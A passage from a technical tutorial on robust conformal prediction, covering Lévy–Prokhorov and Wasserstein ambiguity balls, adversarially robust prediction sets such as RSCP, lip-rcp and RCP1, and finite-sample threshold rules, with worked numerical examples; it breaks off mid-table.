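Regression labels are quantities, so ε can cover small errors in them. For example, a scale that is off by 50 grams causes a local error, while entering grams in a field for kilograms causes a global one.

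### W_∞ balls and adversarial attacks

When ρ = 0 and the distance between different labels is still infinite, the ball contains the distributions that result from moving every input by at most ε without changing any labels. Research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model fail, uses the same set under another name. Gendler and colleagues started the conformal branch of this research. Following them, Massena and colleagues call a prediction set robust if it has coverage of at least 1 − α for every random input X̃ that always lies within ε of the clean input X.

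The two conditions are equivalent. By the random-variable form of the LP ball with ρ = 0, a distribution is in the ball exactly when it is the distribution of Z + N, where the noise N has length at most ε. Here N can change only the input, so the moved input is the X̃ of the definition. It may depend on X, Y and additional randomness. For a given threshold, coverage depends only on the distribution of the test point, so it is the same whether we describe the distribution or the attacker.

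The most damaging attacker moves each input to the point within ε where the true label's score is highest. No score can rise by more than kε, so raising the threshold by kε protects against this attack. Subtracting kε from every candidate label's score at test time has the same effect.

Methods that maintain coverage under such attacks also have a coverage guarantee on the full LP ball, because replacing a fraction ρ of the cases can lower coverage by at most ρ. For example, a method with 95% coverage under every attack of size ε has at least 94% coverage on the LP ball with ρ = 0.01.

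Random noise is a milder threat than an attacker, and Ghosh and colleagues proposed a weaker guarantee for it in 2023. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this guarantee as applying to only a chosen proportion of perturbations drawn from a specified distribution.

### Averaging the score over noisy copies

For most neural networks, k is unknown. In 2022, Gendler and colleagues avoided the need for it with randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which replaces the score at x with its average over many noisy copies of x. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs have largely overlapping distributions, so their average scores must be similar, however sharply the original score varies.

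For Gaussian noise the limit is exact. Let the score lie between 0 and 1, and let m be its average when noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate is centered at x. If the center moves a distance r, the average can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ),

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. To see why, consider which score function would gain the most from the move. It equals 1 where the new noise density is highest relative to the old one, and 0 elsewhere. With Gaussian noise, the region where it equals 1 is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Only the direction of the move then matters, and the problem becomes a calculation with a one-dimensional normal distribution.

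RSCP uses Φ⁻¹(m) as its score. By the formula, a move of length r changes this score by at most r/σ, so k = 1/σ for any model. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes raising the threshold by ε/σ to account for this. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, a threshold equivalent to an average score of 0.90 rises to the equivalent of 0.963. More noise makes k smaller, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

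The method's weakness is that the average can only be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues did not account for the estimation error, so their formal guarantee did not hold, although the method performed well in experiments. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, a corrected version, RSCP+, adds a safety margin, so it often returns trivial prediction sets.

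Each noisy copy also requires a forward pass (one complete run of the network). Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) report in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* that the early smoothing methods needed about 10,000 copies per input to produce acceptably small sets. The BinCP method, from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), reduced this to about 200 by using a quantile of the noisy scores instead of their average.

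### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Massena and colleagues choose the network so that k is known from the start. If the network has Lipschitz constant Lₙ, and the score is a Lipschitz function of the network's output with constant Lₛ, then k = Lₙ × Lₛ works. For an ordinary trained network, computing the smallest valid Lₙ is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid Lₙ, but it is usually far too large.

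They therefore build networks from layers that cannot increase Euclidean distances, so Lₙ = 1 by construction. Further constraints on the layers keep the actual steepness close to this limit. Their score for label y is

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y − b)/T),

where f(x)_y is the logit for y, the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and b and T are constants that the user sets. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so Lₛ = 1/(4T). With T = 0.1, k = 2.5, and an attack of size 0.02 can raise a score by at most 0.05.

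This method, lip-rcp, needs one forward pass per input. On ImageNet, with α = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, its prediction sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and covered 97.4% of the test images. CAS, a smoothing method, returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for lip-rcp. The comparison puts CAS at a disadvantage because it used 1,024 noisy copies per image, about a tenth of the number that Zargarbashi and colleagues say such methods need. Although lip-rcp did better, a set of 111 labels is of little use to most people, and ε = 0.02 is a very small attack.

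The known constant can also be used to audit ordinary conformal prediction without changing its threshold. On a separate set of labelled examples, one counts how many scores would remain at or below the threshold if each rose by kε. After correcting for the finite number of examples, Massena and colleagues obtain a lower limit on coverage under attack that, with high probability, holds for all values of ε at once. The separate examples are essential. Gendler and colleagues had stated a theorem that gave a similar limit without them, but Massena and colleagues found an error in it that resembles overfitting. A 2024 paper on CAS had repeated the error.

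*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* leaves the network unchanged and bounds its output near each data point with a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a region of inputs. This method works for any norm the verifier supports, which for many verifiers includes the maximum norm, and it does not rely on a single slope for the whole data space. But verification becomes slow and imprecise for large networks, and Massena and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet.

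### RCP1: one noisy copy per input

Zargarbashi and colleagues presented RCP1 at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. It works with any model and needs a single forward pass, because it never estimates an average:

1. Add one draw of Gaussian noise to each calibration input and compute the score of the noisy input.
2. Set the threshold for a coverage level 1 − α′ that is higher than the target 1 − α.
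3. Add one draw of noise to the test input, and return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

All inputs get noise from the same distribution, so the noisy scores are exchangeable, and coverage without an attack is at least 1 − α′.

To find the coverage under attack, hold the calibration scores and the test point fixed. Let b be the probability, over the test noise alone, that the prediction set contains the true label. If an attacker moves the input by at most r, the Gaussian formula, applied to the probability of a miss, shows that b falls to no less than

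h(b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ).

We know that b is at least 1 − α′ on average, but b may be near 1 for some images and low for others. The average of h(b) is what matters. Because h is convex, this average is at least h of the average, and therefore at least h(1 − α′). Choosing

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ)

makes this lower limit equal to the target, 1 − α.

In RCP1, noise converts a movement of the input into a change of probability. The method does not bound how much any one score can change. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the noisy versions of a clean and an attacked input have a TV distance of at most 0.197, although the inputs themselves do not overlap at all. At these values, a threshold set for 90% coverage guarantees only 78.3% under attack, and a threshold set for 96.3% guarantees 90%.

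Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RCP1 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using a ResNet, a standard image network, and a target coverage of 90%. The coverage levels below come from the formula, and the set sizes are averages over 100 random calibration sets.

| Attack radius r | Level 1 − α′, σ = 0.25 | Labels per set | Level 1 − α′, σ = 0.5 | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 93.6% | 2.2 | 91.9% | 2.7 |
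| 0.12 | 96.1% | 2.6 | 93.6% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 4.2 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 99.95% | 10 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | >99.99% | 10 | 99.7% | 10 |

Weak noise gives smaller sets for small attacks, and strong noise gives smaller sets for larger attacks. The sets with all ten labels occur because each run calibrated on a tenth of 2,048 images, about 205. With 205 scores, no finite threshold can guarantee coverage above 205/206, or 99.5%, so beyond that level the threshold is set to infinity by convention. More calibration images would extend the range of radii that have a finite threshold.

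BinCP needs many more passes per image to match RCP1's set sizes. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, its sets had 0.43 more labels than RCP1's with 100 passes per image, and 0.26 fewer with 200. At r = 0.75, BinCP with 150 passes returned about six labels, while RCP1 returned all ten. BinCP is therefore the better choice when computing power is unlimited. But with a large pipeline that denoises each image and then classifies it with a vision transformer, 5,000 ImageNet images took less than 3 minutes with RCP1 and almost 6 hours with 128 passes per image.

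On ImageNet with a ResNet, RCP1's sets contained 14 labels on average at r = 0.06, 34 at r = 0.25 and 98 at r = 0.50. At r = 1, they contained all 1,000. Set sizes varied widely, and at r = 0.25, 43% of the sets had ten labels or fewer. Even at r = 0.50, the average is below lip-rcp's 111 labels at a radius of 0.02, but the networks differ. RCP1 also had smaller sets when Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at small radii. There it used a vision transformer that was 97.9% accurate before noise was added, so part of the advantage may come from a better classifier. Being able to use such a classifier is a benefit of RCP1, since lip-rcp requires a specially built network.

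With lip-rcp, if the prediction set for a clean image contains the true label at the ordinary threshold, the enlarged set for every attacked version does too. RCP1's guarantee is weaker in that it ensures coverage under attack only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot know what noise the software will add later, but an attacker who studies a system that reuses a fixed random seed could learn its noise. Because of the random draw, the size of RCP1's set for a given image also varies more from run to run than BinCP's.

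## How does a Lévy–Prokhorov ball change the threshold?

An LP ball on the scores raises the threshold in two ways. The global radius ρ moves it to a higher quantile of the calibration scores, and the local radius ε then adds a fixed amount, equal to ε. From here on, P is the distribution of the calibration scores, F is its CDF, and ε is in the units of the score. For a ball on the data, kε replaces ε, where k is the Lipschitz constant of the score.

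Writing Quant(β; P) for the β-quantile of P, Aolaritei and colleagues prove two formulas:

worst-case coverage at threshold q = F(q − ε) − ρ

worst-case β-quantile = Quant(β + ρ; P) + ε

If the first expression is negative, the worst-case coverage is 0. The second requires β + ρ to be at most 1.

### The lowest possible coverage

Take any distribution Q in the ball, and a coupling of S ~ P and S′ ~ Q in which the two scores are more than ε apart with probability at most ρ. If S is at or below q − ε, then S′ is at or below q, unless the two scores are more than ε apart. Therefore

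F(q − ε) = P(S ≤ q − ε) ≤ P(S′ ≤ q) + ρ,

and coverage under Q is at least F(q − ε) − ρ. Strassen's condition on sets gives the same inequality if A is the set of all scores above q.

Coverage can fall all the way to this bound. To build a distribution that gets there:

1. Slide every score up by ε. A score is now at or below q only if it started at or below q − ε, so coverage is F(q − ε).
2. Take a slice of mass ρ from just below q and lift it to just above q. Coverage is now F(q − ε) − ρ.

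All the mass outside the slice has moved by exactly ε, and the slice has mass ρ, so the new distribution is in the ball. (If many scores share one value, the slice may include only some of them.)

In the exponential example, the ordinary threshold is 2.303. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, sliding the scores reduces coverage from 90% to 87.8%, as before, and lifting the slice reduces it to 84.8%. After the slide, the slice consists of the scores between 2.083 and 2.303, so none of them has to rise by more than about 0.22 to cross the threshold. The ball allows them to rise much further, but this wouldn't reduce coverage any more, because the prediction set excludes the true label however far its score is above the threshold.

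Coverage at q is also the same whichever covered scores go into the slice. Suppose the slice consists of the lowest scores instead, and they all move to some very high value M. Then coverage is F(t − ε) − ρ (or 0, if that is negative) at every threshold t below M, so this one distribution is the worst case for all those thresholds. Its CDF is F shifted right by ε and down by ρ. Aolaritei and colleagues use a sequence of distributions that approaches the bound, with a slice next to the threshold.

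LP_ε is symmetric, so exchanging P and Q in the coupling argument also gives an upper bound of F(q + ε) + ρ on coverage at q.

### The worst-case quantile

The formula for the quantile follows from the one for coverage. A threshold q gives coverage of at least β under every distribution in the ball exactly when F(q − ε) − ρ ≥ β. This is the same as F(q − ε) ≥ β + ρ, which by the definition of a quantile means q − ε ≥ Quant(β + ρ; P). The smallest such threshold is Quant(β + ρ; P) + ε.

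For the exponential example with 90% coverage, the 0.93-quantile is −ln 0.07 ≈ 2.659, and adding 0.2 gives a threshold of 2.859. The ordinary threshold is 2.303, so the global radius accounts for 0.357 of the increase and the local radius for 0.2. At the new threshold, coverage is between 90% and 98.3% for any test distribution in the ball. With no shift, coverage is 94.3%.

Increasing ε raises the threshold by the same amount for any score distribution, but the effect of ρ depends on how densely the scores lie near the quantile. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses the fact that the slope of the quantile function is one divided by the density, so a small ρ raises the threshold by roughly ρ divided by the density at the ordinary quantile. In the exponential example, the density there is 0.1, which gives 0.03/0.1 = 0.30.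 The actual increase is 0.357 because the density falls as the scores get larger. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 and the threshold would rise by only 0.03.

With ε fixed at 0.2, the exponential example gives:

| ρ | Worst-case coverage at the ordinary threshold, 2.303 | Threshold that guarantees 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 2.503 |
| 0.03 | 84.8% | 2.859 |
| 0.05 | 82.8% | 3.196 |
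| 0.08 | 79.8% | 4.112 |
| 0.09 | 78.8% | 4.805 |
| 0.099 | 77.9% | 7.108 |
| 0.10 | 77.8% | infinite |

Each percentage point of outliers costs one point of coverage, but the threshold that repairs the loss rises faster and faster.

If the score distribution has a gap, even a tiny ρ can raise the threshold a lot. For example, a distribution with mass 0.8 at 1 and 0.2 at 3 has a 0.8-quantile of 1. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0, the worst-case 0.8-quantile is 1.2. With any ρ between 0 and 0.2, it is 3.2, because moving any mass from 1.2 to 3.2 leaves less than 0.8 at the lower point.

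A single shift has a curve of valid radius pairs (ε, ρ), and each pair gives a valid threshold. Suppose each exponentially distributed score rises by an independent, exponentially distributed amount with mean 0.05. A fraction e^(−20ε) of the scores then rise by more than ε, so the shift lies in the ball with radii ε and ρ = e^(−20ε) for every ε ≥ 0.

| ε | ρ | Threshold that guarantees 90% |
|---|---|---|
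| 0.15 | 0.050 | 3.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.018 | 2.70 |
| 0.27 | 0.0045 | 2.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.0003 | 2.71 |

All four thresholds are valid, and 2.62 is close to the lowest any pair gives. The exact 0.9-quantile of the shifted scores is 2.35, so even the best ball gives a higher threshold than this shift requires. A user should choose a pair before looking at the calibration scores, because the finite-sample guarantee below applies to one fixed pair.

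### The limit on the global radius

If ρ is greater than 1 − β, the worst-case β-quantile is infinite. Moving a fraction ρ of the mass to a point M leaves less than β of it below M, so the β-quantile is at least M, and M can be as large as we like. For a prediction set, β = 1 − α, so the limit on ρ is α, the tolerated miss rate. A user who wants 95% coverage cannot protect against 6% arbitrary outliers with a finite threshold, because the outliers alone can cause a 6% miss rate.

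In the borderline case ρ = 1 − β, the formula gives a threshold of Quant(1; P) + ε, the top of the score range plus ε. This is infinite for exponential scores but finite for bounded ones. A finite threshold doesn't help if the score is one minus a probability, because a threshold at the top of that range already admits every label.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Aolaritei and colleagues state that the worst-case quantile equals Quant(1; P) whenever ρ ≥ 1 − β. This conflicts with their next example, which takes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Quant(1; P) = 1, and moves a fraction ρ of the mass to the point n. They conclude that the β-quantile is then at least n, and so grows without limit as n increases. This is correct for ρ > 1 − β, but at ρ = 1 − β a mass of β remains between 0 and 1, so the β-quantile stays there. The slip does not affect their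 later results, which assume ρ < 1 − β.

### The rule for n calibration scores

In practice we don't know P, only n scores drawn from it. Let S₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest of them, and use the threshold S₍ₖ₎ + ε. Once the calibration data are in hand, this threshold is a fixed number, so the formula for worst-case coverage applies to it. Under any Q in the ball, coverage is at least

F(S₍ₖ₎ + ε − ε) − ρ = F(S₍ₖ₎) − ρ.

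The local radius cancels because the threshold has gone up by as much as the scores can. This leaves F(S₍ₖ₎), the probability that a fresh score from P is at most S₍ₖ₎. By the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction, this probability averages at least k/(n+1) over calibration draws. Average coverage under Q is therefore at least k/(n+1) − ρ, which is at least 1 − α when k ≥ (n+1)(1 − α + ρ).

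The rule is to take the k-th smallest calibration score with

k = ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉

and add ε. It is the ordinary procedure with a target of 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α, followed by an increase of ε.

With n = 999, α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.03, the rank rises from 900 to 930. In the exponential example with ε = 0.2, the resulting threshold averages 2.866 over calibration draws, close to the 2.859 we would use if we knew P.

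Rank 930 is also the lowest that works in this example. Suppose we used rank 929, and the test distribution were the one that moves the lowest 3% of scores to a very high value M. That distribution is the worst case for every threshold below M, so coverage would average 92.9% − 3% = 89.9%.

A finite threshold requires k ≤ n, which is the same as

ρ ≤ α − 1/(n+1).

For α = 0.10, the largest possible ρ is 0.09 with 99 calibration scores and 0.099 with 999. By the same condition, 90% coverage requires at least 9 scores without any shift, 14 with ρ = 0.03, and 99 with ρ = 0.09.

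The nine parcels from the first section had errors of up to 2.6 kg, and for α = 0.20 the ordinary threshold was the eighth smallest error, 1.4 kg. Suppose that up to 5% of future parcels may have arbitrary errors, and that small changes in the photographs and scales can raise any other parcel's error by at most 0.15 kg. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.85⌉ = 9, and the threshold is 2.6 + 0.15 = 2.75 kg. A parcel with a predicted weight of 5 kg now gets the interval from 2.25 to 7.75 kg instead of 3.6 to 6.4 kg. Most of the increase comes from using the ninth smallest error instead of the eighth. Because k is rounded up, the same threshold also works if up to 10% of parcels may have arbitrary errors.

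### Theorem 4.1 and the extra rank in Corollary 4.2

The main theorem of Aolaritei and colleagues, Theorem 4.1, starts from a threshold without a finite-sample correction. It takes the (1 − α + ρ)-quantile of the n observed scores, which is the score of rank ⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉, and adds ε. By the argument above, coverage is then at least

⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉/(n+1) − ρ.

The coverage bound can be slightly below the target. With n = 100, α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.03, the rank is 93 and the bound is 89.1%, just under the 90% target. Using n + 1 instead of n in the rank formula raises the rank to 94 and the bound to 90.1%.

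Corollary 4.2 closes this gap by applying the theorem at a lower miss rate, β = α + (α − ρ − 2)/n. (This β is the paper's symbol for a miss rate, not a quantile level.) Multiplying out gives

n(1 − β + ρ) = (n+1)(1 − α + ρ) + 1,

so the corollary's rank is ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉ + 1, one more than necessary. For n = 999 and ρ = 0.03 it is 931.

The extra 1 comes from how the proof handles rounding. The proof requires ⌈n(1 − β + ρ)⌉ to be at least (n+1)(1 − α + ρ), and it ensures this by making n(1 − β + ρ) exceed that number by 1. The brackets round up, so this margin, which would guard against rounding down, is unnecessary. It is enough for n(1 − β + ρ) to equal (n+1)(1 − α + ρ), and replacing the 2 in the corollary's formula with a 1 makes them equal.

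If both radii are 0, there is no shift, and the rule should reduce to ordinary conformal prediction. But for n = 999 and α = 0.10, the corollary gives rank 901, while the ordinary rank is 900. The case ε = 0 provides a second check, because the LP ball is then a TV ball. TV is an f-divergence, so the earlier method of Cauchois and colleagues covers the same ball. *When Environments Shift* restates both methods in its appendix. For the same n and α and a TV ball of radius ρ = 0.03, the f-divergence formula works out to the quantile level (1 + 1/n)(1 − α + ρ), which is rank 930, while the LP formula gives rank 931.

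That paper, from February 2026, uses the corollary unchanged. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, from August 2026, restates it in a way that applies the finite-sample correction twice. It keeps the corollary's corrected level but also adds an infinite value to the list of scores before taking the quantile, which is a common way to make the same correction. This raises the rank in the example to 932.

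The guarantee still holds, because a higher threshold can only increase coverage. With 999 exponential scores, moving from rank 930 to 931 raises the threshold by 0.014 on average. But in small samples, the higher rank can make the threshold infinite. With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.03, a finite threshold requires at least 28 calibration scores under the corollary and 14 under the exact rule. For the nine parcels, the corollary uses the tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so the interval would contain every weight.

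### What the proof assumes

The calibration scores must be independent draws from P, the center of the ball. If the calibration data contain errors, P is the distribution with those errors, and the ball around it must contain the test distribution. Suppose a random 1% of the calibration labels are wrong, and up to 3% of the test cases will be corrupted. The calibration distribution is then within a TV distance of 0.01 of the clean distribution, and the test distribution is within 0.03 of it. The two are therefore within 0.04 of each other, so ρ = 0.04 is large enough.

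Deliberate tampering with the calibration data is a different problem. Someone who has seen the scores can change the ones that matter most, so the scores are no longer independent draws from any distribution. If at most m scores have been changed, we can raise the rank by m. At least k of the k + m smallest scores in the altered list are unchanged, so the score of rank k + m in that list is at least as high as the score of rank k in the original. With 10 altered scores out of 999, the rank goes from 930 to 940.

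The other assumption concerns the test score, which Aolaritei and colleagues require to be independent of the calibration scores and to have a distribution in the ball. The proof works under the weaker condition that the test score's distribution, given the calibration data, lies in the ball around P. The coverage inequality holds for every Q in the ball at once and for every set of calibration data, so Q may depend on those data. An attacker could therefore compute the threshold from the calibration scores and then choose a shift, for example by moving the 3% of test scores just below the threshold above it. Average coverage is still at least 90% if the shift stays within the two radii.

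The coverage guarantee can fail if the test score's distribution is in the ball only on average over the calibration data. For nine calibration scores and α = 0.10, the ordinary threshold is the largest of the nine. Suppose the test score follows P when averaged over the calibration data, so that both radii are 0, but tends to be high when the largest calibration score is low. Under the worst dependence of this kind, the test score exceeds the threshold 32% of the time instead of 10%. Its distribution given the calibration data is then far from P, although the differences cancel out on average.

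### Coverage for a single calibration set

As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee is an average over calibration draws. For a single calibration set, worst-case coverage is F(S₍ₖ₎) − ρ.

For continuous scores, the Beta law from the first section holds at any rank k. Applying F to a score gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, whatever P is, so F(S₍ₖ₎) is the k-th smallest of n such numbers and follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For n = 999 and k = 930, this is Beta(930, 70), with mean 0.93 and standard deviation about 0.008.

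Worst-case coverage is below 90% whenever F(S₍₉₃₀₎) is below 0.93, which happens when at least 930 of the 999 calibration scores are at or below the 0.93-quantile of P. Each score has a 93% chance of being at or below that quantile, so the expected number is 929.07, and the binomial probability of 930 or more is 48.6%. Almost half of all calibration sets therefore give a threshold whose worst-case coverage is below the target. The shortfall is usually small, but for one calibration set in twenty, worst-case coverage is below about 88.6%.

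A higher rank fixes this. For at least 95% of calibration sets to give worst-case coverage of 90% or more, the rank must be the smallest k for which a Beta(k, 1000 − k) variable has at most a 5% probability of being below 0.93. That rank is 943, where the probability is 4.5%, compared with 5.9% at rank 942.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* calls this a two-level guarantee, because it has one probability for the test case and another for the calibration set. For LP balls, the paper raises the quantile level by ρ and by a margin of √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)), where 0.05 is the share of calibration sets that may fall short. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. It is 0.039 here, which leads to rank 969. But the proof works with any rule that controls F(S₍ₖ₎),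 and the paper itself lists two sharper ones for the case without a shift: a Bernstein bound, which takes account of the small variance of rare misses, and the exact Beta calculation. Using each of them with a target of 0.93 gives:

| Rule | Rank | Average worst-case coverage | Calibration sets that fall short | Average threshold, exponential example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee only | 930 | 90.0% | 48.6% | 2.87 |
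| Exact Beta | 943 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 3.07 |
| Bernstein | 957 | 92.7% | about 0.01% | 3.36 |
| Hoeffding | 969 | 93.9% | practically none | 3.69 |

The two bounds give far more certainty than the 5% failure rate the user asked for, which makes the prediction sets larger. The exact calculation is hardly more work, since standard statistical software includes the Beta distribution, and it needs less data. For α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.03, it gives a finite threshold with as few as 42 calibration scores, because 0.93⁴² is just below 0.05, while the Hoeffding rule needs 334.

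The same paper tests the difference on real scores, but without any shift. Each trial used 1,000 randomly drawn ImageNet validation images for calibration and the remaining 49,000 to measure coverage, with a ResNet-152 classifier and a target of 90%. Over 1,000 trials, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.1% on average, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets reached 90% (the Beta law predicts about 52%). With the exact rule, set to succeed for 90% of calibration sets, 90.4% of them reached the target, and the average prediction set grew from 1.8 labels to 2.0. With the Hoeffding rule, all the calibration sets reached the target, and the average prediction set had 2.7 labels.

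With more calibration data, this extra certainty requires less additional coverage on average. With 9,999 scores and ρ = 0.03, the standard deviation of F(S₍ₖ₎) is about a quarter of a percentage point, and the exact rule requires an average worst-case coverage of only 90.4% for worst-case coverage to reach 90% in 95% of calibration sets.

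## What correction do Wasserstein balls of finite order need?

Correcting for an LP ball requires only one quantile of the calibration scores. A Wasserstein ball of finite order p lets a few scores move very far if the others do not move, so how far a quantile can rise depends on every score above it.

As before, P is the distribution of the calibration scores and F is its CDF. F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of P, and q is the ordinary β-quantile, F⁻¹(β). The radius r has the same units as the score. For a ball around the data distribution, kr replaces r, where k is the Lipschitz constant of the score.

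### Raising the upper tail to a common level

On the real line, the cheapest way to turn P into Q matches quantiles: the lowest scores of P become the lowest scores of Q, and so on up to the highest. If G is the CDF of Q, then

W_p(P, Q)^p = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p du.

This makes the ball a convex set of quantile functions, which *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) uses to compute worst-case risks.

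Suppose an adversary wants to raise the β-quantile to t. The top fraction 1 − β of the scores must then all be at t or higher. Scores in this group that already exceed t can stay where they are. The others have to rise to t, and raising them any further would waste the budget. The scores below the β-quantile don't need to move at all. The highest level that the adversary can afford is therefore the t that solves

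∫_β¹ (t − F⁻¹(u))₊^p du = r^p,

where x₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This t is the worst-case β-quantile. (Strictly, it is a supremum. The adversary can get as close to it as they like by raising slightly more of the mass to a slightly lower level.)

For p = 1, t is the level water would reach if a volume r were poured into a vessel whose floor is the graph of the quantile function between β and 1.

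In the exponential example with β = 0.9, the ordinary threshold is 2.303, and the amounts by which the top 10% of scores exceed it again follow the standard exponential distribution. Writing a = t − 2.303, the equation for p = 1 becomes

0.1 × (a − 1 + e^(−a)) = r.

For r = 0.02, the solution is a ≈ 0.707, so the threshold is about 3.01. In the worst case, the 5.1% of scores between 2.303 and 3.01 all rise to 3.01, an average move of 0.39. Other orders and radii give these thresholds:

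| Radius | W₁ | W₂ | W₄ | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.01 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 3.46 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

A radius of 0.2 raises the threshold by 0.2 for W_∞ and by 2.95 for W₁. The W_∞ ball lets every score rise by up to 0.2, but raising the 90% of scores below the quantile doesn't help the adversary. The W₁ ball limits only the average shift, so the adversary can leave those scores unchanged and raise the top 10% by more.

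As p grows, the thresholds fall toward q + r, the worst-case quantile for a W_∞ ball. If we take the p-th root of both sides of the equation and let p go to infinity, the left side approaches the largest value of t − F⁻¹(u) for u above β. This value is t − q if the quantile function has no jump at β, so t approaches q + r.

### Limits from the quantile and the tail mean

The tail mean m is the average of the top fraction 1 − β of the scores. In finance it is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It gives an upper limit on t, and the ordinary quantile gives a lower one:

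q + r(1−β)^(−1/p) ≤ t ≤ m + r(1−β)^(−1/p).

To get the lower limit, we use the fact that every score in the tail is at least q, so none has to rise by more than t − q. Then r^p is at most (1−β)(t − q)^p, and solving for t gives the limit. The upper limit follows from the convexity of x₊^p, which makes its average over the tail at least its value at the average. Therefore r^p is at least (1−β)(t − m)₊^p.

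For exponential scores, m is 3.303. With r = 0.02 and p = 1, the limits are 2.50 and 3.50, and the exact answer of 3.01 is near the middle. With r = 0.2, the limits are 4.30 and 5.30, and the exact answer of 5.25 is close to the upper limit because nearly the whole tail has to rise.

The lower limit alone can show that a W₁ ball is useless. Suppose the score is one minus the probability that a classifier gives to the label, and the target is 90% coverage. A W₁ radius of 0.01 raises the threshold by at least 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If the ordinary threshold is already 0.9 or more, the new one is at least 1, so the prediction set includes every label.

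High coverage targets make the correction much larger. For exponential scores and a W₁ radius of 0.02, the threshold for 99% coverage is 7.55 instead of the ordinary 4.61, and for 99.9% it is 27.9 instead of 6.91. As 1/(1−β) increases, the ordinary quantile grows with its logarithm, while the correction grows like a power of 1/(1−β). *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies this effect for CVaR and similar measures of tail risk, and finds that it is worse for distributions with lighter tails.

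Very small radii also raise the threshold disproportionately. When r is small, only scores just above q have to move, and for p = 1 the threshold rises by about √(2r/f), where f is the density of the scores at q. In the exponential example, a radius of 0.0002 raises the threshold by 0.064, more than 300 times the radius.

In an LP ball, a single distribution is the worst case for a whole range of thresholds. A finite-order Wasserstein ball has no such distribution, because the adversary must choose which quantile to use the budget on. Han and Liu (2024), in *Robust Λ-quantiles and extremal distributions*, use the term extremal distribution for the lowest CDF obtained by taking the worst case separately at every point. Here that distribution is outside the ball, infinitely far from P. By the lower limit, its u-quantile exceeds that of P by at least r(1−u)^(−1/p), and the p-th power of this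 gap, r^p/(1−u), has an infinite integral from 0 to 1.

### The same equation in chance-constrained optimization

A chance constraint requires a decision, such as a power-generation schedule, to satisfy some condition with at least a given probability. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, require this for every distribution in a W₁ ball of radius r around the observed data. They measure how far each data point is from the nearest outcome that violates the condition. If α is the tolerated probability of a violation, the decision is acceptable exactly when moving the fraction α of the data closest to a violation to violating outcomes would shift the distribution by a W₁ distance of at least r.

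For a prediction set, the decision is the threshold t, and a violation is a score above t. A score s is then at distance (t − s)₊ from violation, and the condition becomes the equation above for p = 1. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) derives an equivalent condition, and *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) extends it to any finite order.

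If we treat the nine parcels' errors as the whole distribution P and set α = 0.20, the adversary needs 1.8 parcels to miss. The parcel with an error of 2.6 kg already misses if t is below 2.6, so 0.8 of the next parcel must rise from 1.4 to t. With r = 0.1, the errors can move by a total of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. Solving 0.8 × (t − 1.4) = 0.9 gives t ≈ 2.53 kg, so an average movement of 100 grams raises the threshold by more than a kilogram.

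A common shortcut in this field is to impose the constraint on CVaR, which for a prediction set gives the upper limit m + r/(1−β). *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs* (Wang, Jiang and Shen, 2026) explains that this shortcut is too cautious because it accounts for how badly the condition fails, although only whether it fails matters. In one of the paper's examples, the minimum objective value is 1.1, but the shortcut's decision gives about 3.4.

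When the decision has many components, the exact problem is NP-hard and needs approximation. A threshold is a single number, though, and the transport cost of reaching t increases with t, so if we knew F, we could easily compute the worst-case quantile by bisection.

### Why the calibration scores do not give a simple rule

The difficulty is statistical. Consider three score distributions, all with a 0.9-quantile of 2.303, and a W₁ ball of radius 0.02:

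| The top 10% of scores | Worst-case 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|
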